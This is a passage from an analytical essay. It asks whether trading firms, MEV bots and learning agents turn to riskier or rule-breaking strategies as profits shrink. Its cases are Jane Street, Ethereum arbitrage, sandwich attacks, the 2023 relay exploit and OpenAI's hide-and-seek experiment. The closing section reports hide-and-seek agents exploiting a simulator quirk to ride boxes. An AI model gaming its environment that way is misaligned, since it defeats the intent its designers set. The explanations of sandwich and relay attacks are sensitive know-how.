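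The three days in May 2025 offer the drift claim more support. SEBI alleges that Jane Street marked the close on all three days, when tighter rules and a formal warning had already made continuing riskier. This could suggest that the firm took greater legal risks as easier opportunities disappeared, but SEBI alleges that it had already used the same method in October 2023, when profits were rising.

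SEBI ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options and took most of its cases from the 30 most profitable, so any manipulation in less profitable months was less likely to be included. This may make the alleged conduct look more closely tied to high profits than it was. The lawsuit is too heavily redacted to tell whether the secret strategy included the trades that SEBI objects to.

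If SEBI is right, a rich opportunity probably attracted the conduct, since the options market was hundreds of times larger than the share market that determined its payouts. The claim that high profits attracted it is harder to support, because some of those profits would have come from the manipulation itself. As at Athena, people developed the strategy, with a team that grew from five to about 25, so the case doesn't involve programs that learned to manipulate by themselves.

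### Why counting enforcement cases cannot settle the question

Counting all manipulation cases wouldn't reliably show whether firms manipulate more as profits fall, because the count also depends on how many firms trade and how likely regulators are to catch manipulators. Suppose 100 firms trade, 5% manipulate and regulators catch a tenth of the manipulators each year. That produces an average of one case every two years. If the number of firms and the chance of detection both double, there will be two cases a year, four times as many, even though the share of firms that manipulate hasn't changed.

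Both have changed in practice, and so has the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing in American futures markets, so some later cases reflect a clearer prohibition. Automated trading also spread to new markets, including the one behind the criminal case over Ethereum bots. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian companies over a similar pattern in smaller stocks (*SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Regulators learn from earlier cases, and SEBI may have found these companies partly because it now knew what to look for.

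Competition can make detection more likely. SEBI started looking at Jane Street because the firm had sued a rival. If firms in crowded markets sue or report one another more often, those markets will produce more cases even if the firms behave no worse.

Regulators also bring cases late. Athena manipulated prices in 2009, when industry revenue was high, but the SEC didn't bring its case until 2014, after revenue had fallen. A chart of cases by year would therefore wrongly link Athena's manipulation to a lean period. Yearly totals of penalties and repayments can mislead in the same way. In fiscal year 2025, a single fraud case that began in 2009 accounted for $14.9 billion of the roughly $17.9 billion total (SEC, 2026).

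A better test would apply the same detection method to every firm and every trading day, including the unprofitable ones, and compare the results with each firm's earlier profits. SEBI could do this for Jane Street by running its minute-by-minute analysis on every expiry day since January 2023.

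## Arbitrage bots on Ethereum: from riskless trades to trades with price risk

Outsiders learned about Athena's and Jane Street's trades from regulators and a lawsuit. Ethereum's blockchain is a public record, so anyone can look up a bot's trades and what it paid to go first. The record shows what looks like drift, since early arbitrage bots mostly made trades with no price risk, but by 2023 a kind of arbitrage with some price risk was more common. To tell whether crowding caused the change, it helps to know how a bot's trade reaches the blockchain and who gets paid along the way.

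### How a trade gets into a block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. For each block the network picks one validator at random, and that validator has the final say over which transactions go in and in what order. Most validators leave the work to specialists. Outside firms built around 90% of blocks by late 2023, according to *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib, 2024). An arbitrage trade then passes through three hands:

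1. A searcher, who runs bots that look for MEV, finds an opportunity and sends a transaction privately to one or more builders, with an offer of payment. Privacy matters because rival bots watch the public queue of waiting transactions and copy what they find there.
2. A builder combines searchers' transactions with those of ordinary users into a block, and bids to have the validator use it.
3. The validator accepts the highest bid before seeing what is in the block, and then publishes it.

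Bidding happens in two rounds. Searchers pay builders for a good place in the block, and builders pass some of that money on to the validator.

### A trade with no price risk

Much of the trading on Ethereum takes place on decentralised exchanges, programs that hold pools of tokens and set prices by a formula. In a simple pool of two tokens, the product of the two amounts must stay constant, so buying a token raises its price.

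Suppose one pool holds 1,000 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 3,000,000 digital dollars. Its price is $3,000 per ether. A second pool holds 1,000 ether and 3,060,000 dollars, so its price is $3,060. Ignoring the pools' own fees, the best trade is to move about 5 ether from the first pool to the second:

1. The bot buys 5 ether from the first pool for $15,075.
2. It sells them to the second pool for $15,224, which puts it $149 ahead. Both pools now have a price of about $3,030.
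3. It pays, say, a $9 network fee and $120 to the builder for going first. That leaves $20.

All of this happens inside one transaction, which the blockchain carries out either completely or not at all. Programmers call this property atomic, so the trade is known as an atomic arbitrage. If a rival made the same trade a moment earlier, 5 ether would now cost $15,228 and sell for only $15,073. To avoid such a loss, the bot's transaction ends with an instruction to cancel everything unless the bot has made money. The bot is never left holding ether whose price could fall. It also doesn't need $15,075 of its own, because it can borrow the money and repay it within the same transaction.

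### Who gets the profit

A trade this safe attracts rival bots, which bid against one another for priority. In the example, the bidding can continue until the builder receives $140 and the winning bot keeps nothing.

At first the bidding was public, as Philip Daian and colleagues described in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Miners then did the job that validators do now. Bots watched one another's offers in the public queue and repeatedly raised their own. Transactions that lost the auction often ended up in the block anyway, and their senders paid a fee for a failed trade. A bot could therefore lose money even though atomic arbitrage had no price risk.

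From 2021, the research organisation Flashbots offered a private channel for sealed bids. A losing bid usually stayed out of the block and cost nothing, which made atomic arbitrage safer, but not more profitable for long. *Distribution of MEV Surplus*, published in 2023 by the investment firm Galaxy, reported that profits had moved from searchers to validators over time and had recently begun to move back. Validators still took most of the observable MEV, though Galaxy gave no percentages.

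Sarenche and Liu have better figures for 2023. They analysed 577,264 atomic arbitrages made by 855 bot contracts (a contract is a program stored on the blockchain, and one searcher can run several). The trades brought in $37.8 million, of which the searchers kept $8.9 million (23%) after fees and bids. The data may cover only part of the market, because Galaxy's *Business of Block Space Pt. 2* put revenue from atomic arbitrage that year at $126 million.

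Results varied widely around the average. The 88 busiest contracts made almost nine-tenths of the trades, and the 58 least successful of them typically kept about 1% of their revenue. Another 74 contracts traded rarely and made an average of $375 a trade, compared with $13 for the busy group. The nine most successful of these 74 typically kept 71% of their revenue. Part of the difference arises because Sarenche and Liu selected the second group for its high profit per trade. Still, the bots in that group earned their margins on atomic trades, without taking price risk. They had apparently found trades that few others noticed, which is one of the safe ways to respond to competition.

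*Searcher Competition in Block Building* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) explains why the range is so wide. A searcher can keep at most what its transaction adds to the value of the block. If the best searcher can extract $140 from an opportunity and the runner-up $130, the best searcher keeps at most $10. If both can extract the same amount, it keeps nothing. A searcher's profit therefore depends on how often others find the same trade.

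To approximate conditions in 2024, Mamageishvili and colleagues assumed 125 active searchers, each with a 1% chance of finding any given opportunity. On those figures, only one searcher finds about half of the opportunities that are found at all. If a fairly small improvement in everyone's software raised the chance to 5%, at least two searchers would find about 99% of them, and nearly all the profit would go to validators instead of searchers.

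They also looked at real bids from September 2023 to February 2024. Validators and users received more from opportunities that more bots had bid on. This fits the theory, but the data were in dollars rather than shares, so the same pattern would appear if more valuable opportunities simply attracted more bots.

### Arbitrage with an outside exchange

Prices on a centralised exchange such as Binance, where a company matches the orders, change all the time, but a pool on Ethereum can change its price only when a new block arrives. If ether's price jumps on Binance, the pool's price is out of date for up to 12 seconds, and the first trade in the next block can profit from the difference.

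Suppose the pool sells ether at $3,000 and the price on Binance has risen to $3,006. A searcher offers $400, including the network fee, to buy 100 ether from the pool at the top of the next block. Once the purchase has gone through, the searcher sells 100 ether on Binance:

| Binance price at the time of the sale | Gain on the ether | Profit after the $400 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,009 | $900 | $500 |
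| $3,006 | $600 | $200 |
| $3,003 | $300 | −$100 |

No single transaction can cover both markets, so the searcher can't cancel the purchase if the sale brings in less than expected. It carries inventory risk for as long as it holds the ether. It could avoid this by selling on Binance first, but then the purchase might fail because a rival bid more or the builder left the transaction out. The searcher would then have to replace the 100 ether it had sold, at whatever price it could get.

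Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, modelled a cautious trader who sells first. The trader takes the average profit from an attempt, subtracts a penalty proportional to the standard deviation, and goes ahead only if the result clears a minimum. Suppose success earns $300, failure costs $50, the penalty is half the standard deviation and the minimum is zero. With a 90% chance of success, the average is $265 and the penalty about $52, so the trader goes ahead. If rivals cut the chance to 35%, the average is about $72 and the penalty about $83, so the trader stays out even though the trade would still make money on average.

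In this model, then, crowding makes a careful trader take fewer risks. The drift claim predicts the opposite. The model also implies that many exchange arbitrages never happen because they are too uncertain. In simulations based on prices from July to September 2025, a trader with a 35% chance of success made 535% more trades when the blockchain could confirm them every second instead of every 12. (Adadurov and colleagues work for nuconstruct, a company that is developing a faster system of this kind.)

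### How much price risk the searchers took

Only the Ethereum half of an exchange arbitrage is public, so Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimated the other half in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*. They collected trades from August 2023 to March 2025 that looked like exchange arbitrage, based on signs such as the searcher sending the trade privately and the trade being the first in its direction in a pool. They calculated what the tokens would have been worth on Binance at half-second intervals from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after.

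For 19 of the 23 major searchers, the typical gain peaked and then fell. Wu and colleagues took the peak to be the moment the searcher began selling on the outside exchange, because its selling would push the price against it. For the two largest searchers, SCP and Wintermute, the peak came 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the scheduled time, respectively.

Price risk over such a short time is usually small. If ether typically moves by 3% in a day and its movements are random, it typically moves by about 0.0125% in a second and a half, or $37 on a $300,000 trade. The largest searchers usually earned several times that percentage on a trade before paying for priority. The estimate of ether's movement is too low for most of these trades, because exchange arbitrage happens mostly when prices are jumping. Even so, this arbitrage is much closer to the hedge funds' Treasury trade than to an outright bet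 on the price of ether.

The other four searchers, who made 2.7% of the trades, seem not to have sold within ten seconds. They traded only smaller tokens, whose prices are more volatile. If any searchers in the data were making directional bets, it was probably these four. Wu and colleagues could not estimate their profits, because the method depends on knowing when a searcher sells.

### More trades, fewer searchers

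By this method, the other 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from 7,203,560 trades, an average of $32 per trade. They paid about 61% of this to builders and kept the rest, about $90 million. The revenue and profit estimates are upper bounds in one respect, because they ignore how much a searcher's own selling moves the price.

Daily trades grew about sevenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and early 2025, but the number of active major searchers fell from 23 to 11. By then three of them, Wintermute, SCP and one that Wu and colleagues nicknamed Kayle, had 90% of the volume. The market was already concentrated between September 2022 and October 2023, when Heimbach and colleagues found that 11 searchers made more than 80% of the trades by volume and two made almost half.

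Several of the smaller searchers stopped trading. They had good margins but were making fewer trades, because they were losing auctions to rivals who were willing to pay builders more. Some of those rivals ran the builders they were paying. Thin margins don't explain the exits well, because searchers who spread their trades among several builders typically kept 30% to 70% of their revenue, while most of those tied to one builder kept 20% to 40%. One small searcher, nicknamed Maokai, typically made $35 on a trade, compared with less than $2 for Wintermute.

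### Joining a builder

Suppose two builders each have ordinary transactions worth $100, and a searcher will pay $25 to have an arbitrage included. If the searcher sends its trade to both builders, each can bid up to $125 for the block, and competition pushes the winning bid close to that. If the searcher sends it to only one builder, the other can bid no more than $100. The builder with the arbitrage wins the block for $101 and has $24 left, which it can share with the searcher. The validator then receives $101 instead of nearly $125, even though the arbitrage is the same.

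A searcher can get this advantage by owning a builder. SCP shared an owner with beaverbuild, one of the largest builders, and Wintermute with another, rsync. In blocks made by their own builders, both searchers passed on nearly 90% of their arbitrage earnings.

Heimbach and colleagues examined one example in detail, a block from October 16, 2023. Just before it, the price of ether on Binance had risen by 0.6%, and the price of bitcoin by 1.3%, in less than ten seconds. The block contained 26 exchange arbitrages worth $6 million, and rsync's own searcher made 23 of them. The searcher paid 11.15 ether for priority, which more than covered the 10.32 ether (about $16,000 at the day's price) that rsync paid to win the block. The trades raised ether's price in one pool from $1,563.57 to $1,574.15, almost exactly its price on Binance.

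This arrangement makes it hard to tell whether profits fell. Wu and colleagues estimated that SCP made a profit of $11 million over 19 months from its trades in beaverbuild's blocks, a thin margin on its revenue. But beaverbuild made $67 million over the same period, partly from SCP's payments. Someone who saw only SCP's accounts might conclude that competition had used up the profit, when the owner had actually moved it to beaverbuild.

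Other searchers made deals with builders they did not own. Kayle was a minor searcher until about June 2024, when it began to send its better trades to Titan, a large independent builder. Over the next four months, Titan's share of blocks rose and fell with the share of arbitrage that Kayle sent it. Wu and colleagues think Kayle and Titan strengthened each other, though the correlation doesn't prove it. Another searcher, nicknamed Graves, sent everything to Titan and paid it about $353,000 out of estimated revenue of $173,000. Graves was the only one of the 19 searchers with an overall loss, but Titan may have refunded some of the money privately, in which case Graves may not have lost anything.

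Block building also became more concentrated. In late 2022 no builder made more than a fifth of the blocks. From October 2023 to March 2024, three builders made 80% of the blocks that validators bought through the main auction system, according to *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024). By May 2026 one builder, Titan, was making about half.

Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, followed the money that reached builders from all sources, including ordinary users. Together with the earlier figures, their data give a rough picture of who kept what:

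| Period | Revenue | Who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37.8 million from atomic arbitrage | Searchers 23%, with the rest going on fees and bids |
| August 2023 to March 2025 | $233.8 million from exchange arbitrage, after basic network fees | Searchers 39%, builders 61% |
| January 2024 to August 2026 | About $1.76 billion in block revenue of all kinds | Validators 77%, builders 23% |

The rows come from different methods, and none includes private refunds from builders to searchers. The last row also doesn't show the recent rise in what Titan keeps. In mid-2025 Titan kept about 30 cents for every dollar it paid to validators. By the summer of 2026 it kept more than 80 cents, before refunds, and it took 80% to 85% of all the money that builders kept. Exclusive deals seem to be the main reason. Rosenmayr and Samadi think five of the seven addresses that paid the most for priority sent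 their transactions to a single builder.

So the long movement of profit towards validators has partly reversed, and searchers and builders achieved this by competing less, without any need for riskier trades. Rosenmayr and Samadi see the arrangements more favourably, as services that builders have to keep earning, and point out that searchers have switched builders when they were dissatisfied. (They work for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company.)

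When Wintermute and SCP came under pressure, the most visible thing they changed was whom they worked with. Wintermute's builder lost market share in 2024 and closed in December 2025, and Wintermute now seems to send its arbitrage only to Titan. SCP's owner replaced its builder, beaverbuild, by joining BuilderNet, a system in which several builders share transactions. SCP's arbitrage bots stayed with BuilderNet and lost market share, and one of SCP's two main contracts stopped trading in late December 2025.

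### Did the same searchers take on more risk?

From September 2022 to October 2023, Heimbach and colleagues counted a daily average of 5,216 trades that were probably exchange arbitrage and 1,245 atomic arbitrages. This would be a good example of drift if atomic searchers had moved to exchange arbitrage because bidding had used up their profits.

The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Exchange arbitrage has been possible since the first decentralised exchanges opened, and it became easier in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its miners with validators. Searchers could then find out in advance who would propose the next block and send trades to builders without exposing them to copying. The volume of exchange arbitrage also rose and fell with the volatility of ether and bitcoin, with correlations of about 0.73. Searchers traded most when price gaps were large,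 so the size of the opportunity explains much of the variation in their trading without reference to the profits from atomic arbitrage.

The identity of the searchers is also evidence against drift. Wintermute is a cryptocurrency market maker, and several of the other large searchers are rumoured to belong to high-frequency trading firms from traditional finance. Such firms already had the capital, the fast connections and the experience of holding an asset for a second or two, so exchange arbitrage was familiar to them. If the rumours are right, arbitrage on Ethereum became riskier mainly through selection, as firms used to this kind of risk entered the market.

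Searchers kept a higher share in exchange arbitrage than in atomic arbitrage (39% against 23%), which fits this account. Anyone with good software can attempt an atomic arbitrage, even with borrowed money. Exchange arbitrage requires capital in two places and a willingness to lose on some trades, so fewer rivals can bid the profit away.

None of these studies tracks what atomic searchers did next, so some searchers may have moved to trades with price risk under new contracts. The data from Base have the same uncertainty. Searchers did not all abandon atomic arbitrage, which still accounted for 577,264 trades in 2023.

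The best evidence that an individual operator changed its strategy comes from within exchange arbitrage. Heimbach and colleagues linked three successive bots to the operator rsync, partly because two of them ran identical code. The typical trade became smaller with each new bot, and the share of trades among the five most popular tokens fell from 87% to 72% and then 67%. The researchers suggest that rsync may have been turning to trades that fewer rivals wanted.

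Less popular tokens are more volatile and harder to sell, so holding them carries more price risk. Wu and colleagues found that searchers who specialised in them typically earned 0.2% to 1.2% on a trade before paying for priority, compared with less than 0.1% for those who traded mainly ether, bitcoin and digital dollars. The operator of the three bots may therefore have accepted more risk per dollar, on smaller trades, to get away from competitors.

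However, the change was modest. The five popular tokens' share of volume fell only from 92% to 86%, and Wintermute, the searcher behind rsync, still traded mainly the major tokens in data up to March 2025. There is also no record of what the first two bots earned, so it isn't clear that their profits had fallen before the operator replaced them.

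## Ethereum bots that exploit other traders: sandwich attacks and the 2023 relay case

Searchers run both sandwich bots and arbitrage bots, but a sandwich bot takes each profit from a particular person's trade. Sandwich bots face little price risk, so if arbitrage bots turned to sandwiching when their margins fell, other people bore most of the extra risk.

### How a sandwich attack works

Take the earlier pool with 1,000 ether and 3,000,000 digital dollars, and ignore the pool's fees. A user sends an order to buy ether with $60,000. Prices can move while the order waits, so the user agrees to accept up to 2% less ether than the pool currently offers. Left alone, the order would buy 19.61 ether. A sandwich bot sees it in the public queue and arranges three trades in a row:

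1. The bot buys 9.90 ether for $30,000, which raises the price.
2. The user's order goes through at the higher price and buys only 19.23 ether. It also pushes the price up further.
3. The bot sells its 9.90 ether for $31,194.

The bot gains $1,194 before paying for priority. The user ends up with 0.38 ether less, worth about the same amount at the new price. The bot sizes its purchase to keep the user's loss just under 2%, because otherwise the user's order would fail and wouldn't push the price up for the bot.

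*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich attack from May 10, 2025. A user spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO and received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million. The bot made about $128 but kept only $4.32 after costs, and most of the rest went to the builder.

The legal status of sandwiching is contested. The bot moves the price to profit from the user's order, which resembles manipulation. But its trades are real, the order was public, and the user had agreed to accept a price as bad as the one they got. The bot also has no clients, unlike a stockbroker, who would breach a duty by trading ahead of a client. Herszenhorn and Dolmetsch (2025) reported that people in the cryptocurrency business were divided over whether the practice is legal or ethical.

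### Did bots turn to sandwiching as arbitrage margins fell?

Sandwiching became prominent around 2020, before private channels and sealed bids changed how searchers competed. In *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum*, Chi, He and colleagues (2024) counted arbitrage trades and sandwich attacks up to August 2023. For later years, the sandwich figures below come from *The Marginal Effects* and *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026). The arbitrage figures come from the studies of atomic arbitrage described earlier and end in 2023.

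| Measure | Plain arbitrage | Sandwich attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total up to August 2023 | 6.33 million | 3.02 million |
| Trades per day, first estimate | About 1,250 (September 2022 to October 2023) | More than 4,400 (October 2022 to September 2024) |
| Trades per day, second estimate | About 1,600 (2023) | About 1,600 (July 2023 to June 2026) |
| Gain per trade | $65 on average, of which the searcher kept $15 (2023) | About $10 at the median, before fees (July 2023 to June 2026) |

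Counts of arbitrages and sandwiches depend heavily on definitions. At face value, they would support the drift claim, because arbitrages outnumbered sandwiches two to one until 2023 and sandwiches then caught up or pulled ahead. But Heimbach and colleagues counted attacks only by bots that used at least a quarter of their trades for sandwiching, which gave 1.79 million attacks on public orders. A threshold of a tenth would have given 2.74 million.

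Sandwiching did little to help searchers avoid thin margins, because they bid against one another for victims just as they did for price gaps. Chi and colleagues found that the median margin on privately sent trades was 6.7% before Ethereum replaced its miners in September 2022 and 1.9% in the following year. Margins on trades sent through the public queue were far higher, at 47.1% and then 66.6%, but fewer than 40% of attempts there succeeded. By the second period, more than 95% of the trades went through private channels. These figures combine arbitrage and sandwiches, so sandwich margins may have held up slightly better, but there is little sign that they eroded more slowly than arbitrage margins, as a drift toward sandwiching would require.

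Some operators seem to have used sandwich attacks and arbitrage at once. Chi and colleagues found 148,133 transactions that counted as both, because part of a sandwich was also a profitable arbitrage. In Heimbach and colleagues' data, the largest bot made 985,291 of the 1.79 million sandwich attacks, but only 29% of its trades were part of them. A bot like this might shift towards sandwiches when arbitrage pays less, as the Swedish high-frequency firms seem to have shifted between strategies, but nobody has published a history of its margins that would show whether it did.

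### When users began to hide their orders

A better test of the drift claim came when sandwich bots began to run out of victims because more users were sending their orders privately too. The public queue's share of trades on decentralised exchanges fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, and sandwich attacks on public orders fell sharply from late 2024.

The bots could have attacked private orders instead. This is riskier because a bot usually can't place its trades directly around the victim's, so other people's trades can get in between and spoil the attack. Heimbach and colleagues found 195 bots that sandwiched public orders but only seven that specialised in private ones, and a single operator probably runs all seven. About 92% of the seven bots' attacks made money before fees, compared with 99% of attacks on public orders. Over three years, the seven bots made $622,358 and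 paid 59% of it in fees. They started in mid-2024, before the steep fall in public attacks, so a shortage of public victims doesn't explain the timing well.

Most sandwich bots therefore don't seem to have moved to the riskier version when their profits shrank. But the count leaves out bots that attacked private orders only occasionally, and these may have mattered. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, with profits of $293,786, more than the seven specialists kept in three years. It is also unclear whether the other bots quit, found other trades or reappeared under new addresses.

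Private orders leaked partly through services meant to protect users. Some of these services show an order to approved searchers, who bid to trade immediately after it and return part of their profit to the user. In Heimbach and colleagues' data, at least 63% of the victims had used such a service.

Sandwiching did far better on Solana, a rival blockchain. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28.0 million attacks there by 8,631 bots, starting in August 2023. The bots kept $345 million and paid only 10% of their gross profit in fees. High margins explain this boom more naturally than exhausted ones do. The Solana bots did change their methods, but under pressure from enforcement rather than from falling profits. Around the time that the infrastructure firm Jito closed a service that let bots see waiting orders, many more attackers began to spread their trades over several accounts, most likely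 to avoid detection.

### Traps for sandwich bots

Sandwich bots are good targets because they hold a lot of money and react to orders predictably. An attacker can exploit them with a decoy token, which looks ordinary but treats its creator differently from everyone else. The creator sets up a pool for the token and places a large order as bait. A bot might then spend 10 ether on the token, expecting the order to push the price up. When the bot sells, the token's program delivers only a tenth of the bot's tokens to the pool but records a sale of the full amount. The bot gets back roughly 1 ether, and the rest stays in the pool, which the creator owns.

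A token called Salmonella caught sandwich bots in this way in 2021. A bot can protect itself by checking what it received instead of trusting the token's records. Each trap therefore gives operators a reason to write more careful bots and trap-makers a reason to find another weakness. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), the sandwich bot JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to a trap that exploited approvals, the permissions a bot gives other programs to move its tokens.

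These traps are close to manipulation as defined earlier. But they are most profitable when sandwich bots have a lot of money, so their appearance doesn't suggest that profits had run out.

### The April 2023 case

Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used bait on a much larger scale in April 2023. They had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran Ethereum validators. A go-between called a relay hides a block's contents until the validator has committed to it. This protects sandwich bots, because a validator who saw their trades early could separate the trades that make up a sandwich.

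*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the case. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and sandwich bots prepared trades around them. A flaw in the relay's software let the brothers see the block's contents without making a valid commitment, and they added their own transactions. The bots had already bought tokens, assuming they could resell them moments later. At the trial, prosecutors described a bot that had swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens when the brothers interrupted it. The brothers took roughly $25 million in about 12 seconds.

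No published evidence suggests that the brothers carried out the attack because a safer income had dried up. In its announcement of the charges, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the US Department of Justice alleged that they had planned it for several months. The software they exploited had been in use only since 2022, so the opportunity was new as well as large. The brothers designed the scheme themselves, and the automated traders in the case lost money.

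### What the two sides argued

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, among other offences. They argued that the brothers tricked the relay with false information and posed as legitimate validators. In the prosecutors' view, anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave like an honest one. They also cited the brothers' shell companies and their internet searches about money laundering and the crimes in the indictment.

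The defence compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. Two advocacy groups gave the court fuller versions of this argument. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* argues that an "honest" validator is simply one that follows the rules in Ethereum's software. It describes the sandwich bots as competitors who bet large sums on their ability to exploit ordinary users and lost at their own game.

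The brief is less convincing about whether the brothers followed even those rules. Their validator proposed two conflicting blocks, and Ethereum automatically fined it. Coin Center lists conflicting blocks as an example of a "protocol violation", but later asserts that the brothers breached no consensus rule. These statements are consistent only if the fine is a price that validators may choose to pay. If the fine punishes forbidden conduct, the brothers broke a rule written in the code. Reading the code can't settle which it is, because the software imposes the same fine in either case.

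The other group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), focused on fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. Courts have convicted traders of fraud for spoofing, but those traders had agreed to an exchange's rules against it, whereas Ethereum's validators don't agree to any terms of use. The group also quoted Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, who said that if code is law, both the brothers and the bots' owners were playing a fair game.

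### From mistrial to acquittal

At the trial in New York in the autumn of 2025, the lawyers argued over whether the brothers needed to know that they were breaking the law. Judge Jessica Clarke told the jury that the brothers did not need to know this, but that a "wrongful" act required a bad purpose. Jurors deliberated for three days and told Clarke that some had cried and many had not slept, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*. She declared a mistrial on November 7. Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, as Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported.

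Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026, before that trial could take place, and directed the clerk to close the case. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is roughly a falsehood that could influence the person or system receiving it. The relay's software had never checked the false information, so Clarke found that it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Toon notes that her reasoning was similar to that of a 2025 decision that overturned charges over a 2022 exploit of the trading platform Mango Markets.

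The decision is narrower than the slogan "code is law". Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Oddly, her reasoning also means that the brothers benefited from the relay's carelessness. If the software had checked the information and a better forgery had fooled it, the falsehood might well have been material.

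### Whose rules count as rules?

The case is hard to classify as rule-breaking, even under the broad definition used so far. The court found insufficient evidence of the crimes charged. The brothers had no contract with the bots' owners and were their own operators. That leaves the platform's rules, and people disagree about what those are. Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of the block-building software's design, but the developers' intentions were not binding on anyone.

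If the code sets the only rules, then the sandwich bots did nothing wrong to their victims, the makers of decoy tokens did nothing wrong to the bots, and a user who loses 2% of an order has no complaint against anyone. The view is consistent, but it makes rule-breaking almost impossible on Ethereum, because the network rejects transactions that are invalid under its code. A study that adopted this view would find almost no misconduct at any level of profit.

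Measuring deception and losses avoids some of this difficulty. The bait transactions were meant to mislead and did, whatever their legal status. But bluffing is acceptable in games where every player has agreed to it, and the owners of the sandwich bots more plausibly agreed to such a game than the ordinary users whose orders they exploited.

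## Reinforcement-learning agents that compete in games and simulated markets

In the cases so far, people devised the strategies, even where programs carried them out. In reinforcement learning, a program develops its own strategy by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one and gradually favouring those that have brought the highest rewards. In self-play, it trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Researchers can follow the same agents from their first random moves to their final strategies, which is seldom possible with records of real markets.

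### How trial and error treats risk

An agent that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk itself. If it can take either 1 for certain or a gamble that gains 11 or loses 7 with equal chance, it should gamble, because the gamble averages 2. If the gamble averaged 0.9, the agent should take the certain 1, even if its recent profits were poor.

But the agent has to learn these averages from experience. Q-learning, a simple and widely used method, keeps a table with an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every try, the program updates one entry:

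new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × latest result.

The weight *w* sets how much a new result counts. In longer games, the result also includes the discounted value of the situation the action leads to.

Suppose *w* is 0.2 and the program already has the right estimates, 2 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option. It gambles and loses 7. The new estimate is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 7 = 0.2, which is below 1, so the program switches to the safe option. It then stops collecting results from the gamble, and the estimate stays at 0.2. If it had won, it would have kept gambling, and later losses would have corrected the overestimate. Five programs in eight would give up the gamble, the better option, within three tries. Occasional random tries can correct the low estimate, but programmers usually make these rarer as training goes on.

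Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, attributes the effect to learners correcting their overestimates but not their underestimates. The effect works against the drift claim because it steers learners away from bets whose results vary widely, even profitable ones.

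Cautious learners can still destabilize a market. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors who had to decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawing paid a small, certain return, while staying could pay nothing if the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the value that the Q-learning investors assigned to staying, until all of them withdrew, even from funds that could have survived everyone withdrawing. Each investor made the safe choice, but the resulting run left them all worse off. Investors run by language models never withdrew from healthy funds. They did not learn from repeated payoffs, so past defaults did not affect their decisions.

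### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of learning agents that turn to stranger strategies as their old ones fail is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran at OpenAI and described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and -1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

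Nothing in the rewards mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
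| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders defended themselves by locking every box, but this only partly worked because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

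This resembles drift in that the seekers' existing strategy stopped working before the new one appeared, and the same agents changed strategy, since one continuously trained network controlled them all. The seekers would also have had no reason to ride a box while they could still place a ramp next to the shelter.

But riding boxes wasn't riskier in any of the three senses. The game had no rule against it and no penalty for it, and it harmed only opponents in a zero-sum game. Baker and colleagues did take 10 points from agents that strayed too far from the play area. A closer test of the drift claim would penalize riding boxes in a similar way and check whether seekers did it anyway once the ramps were out of reach.

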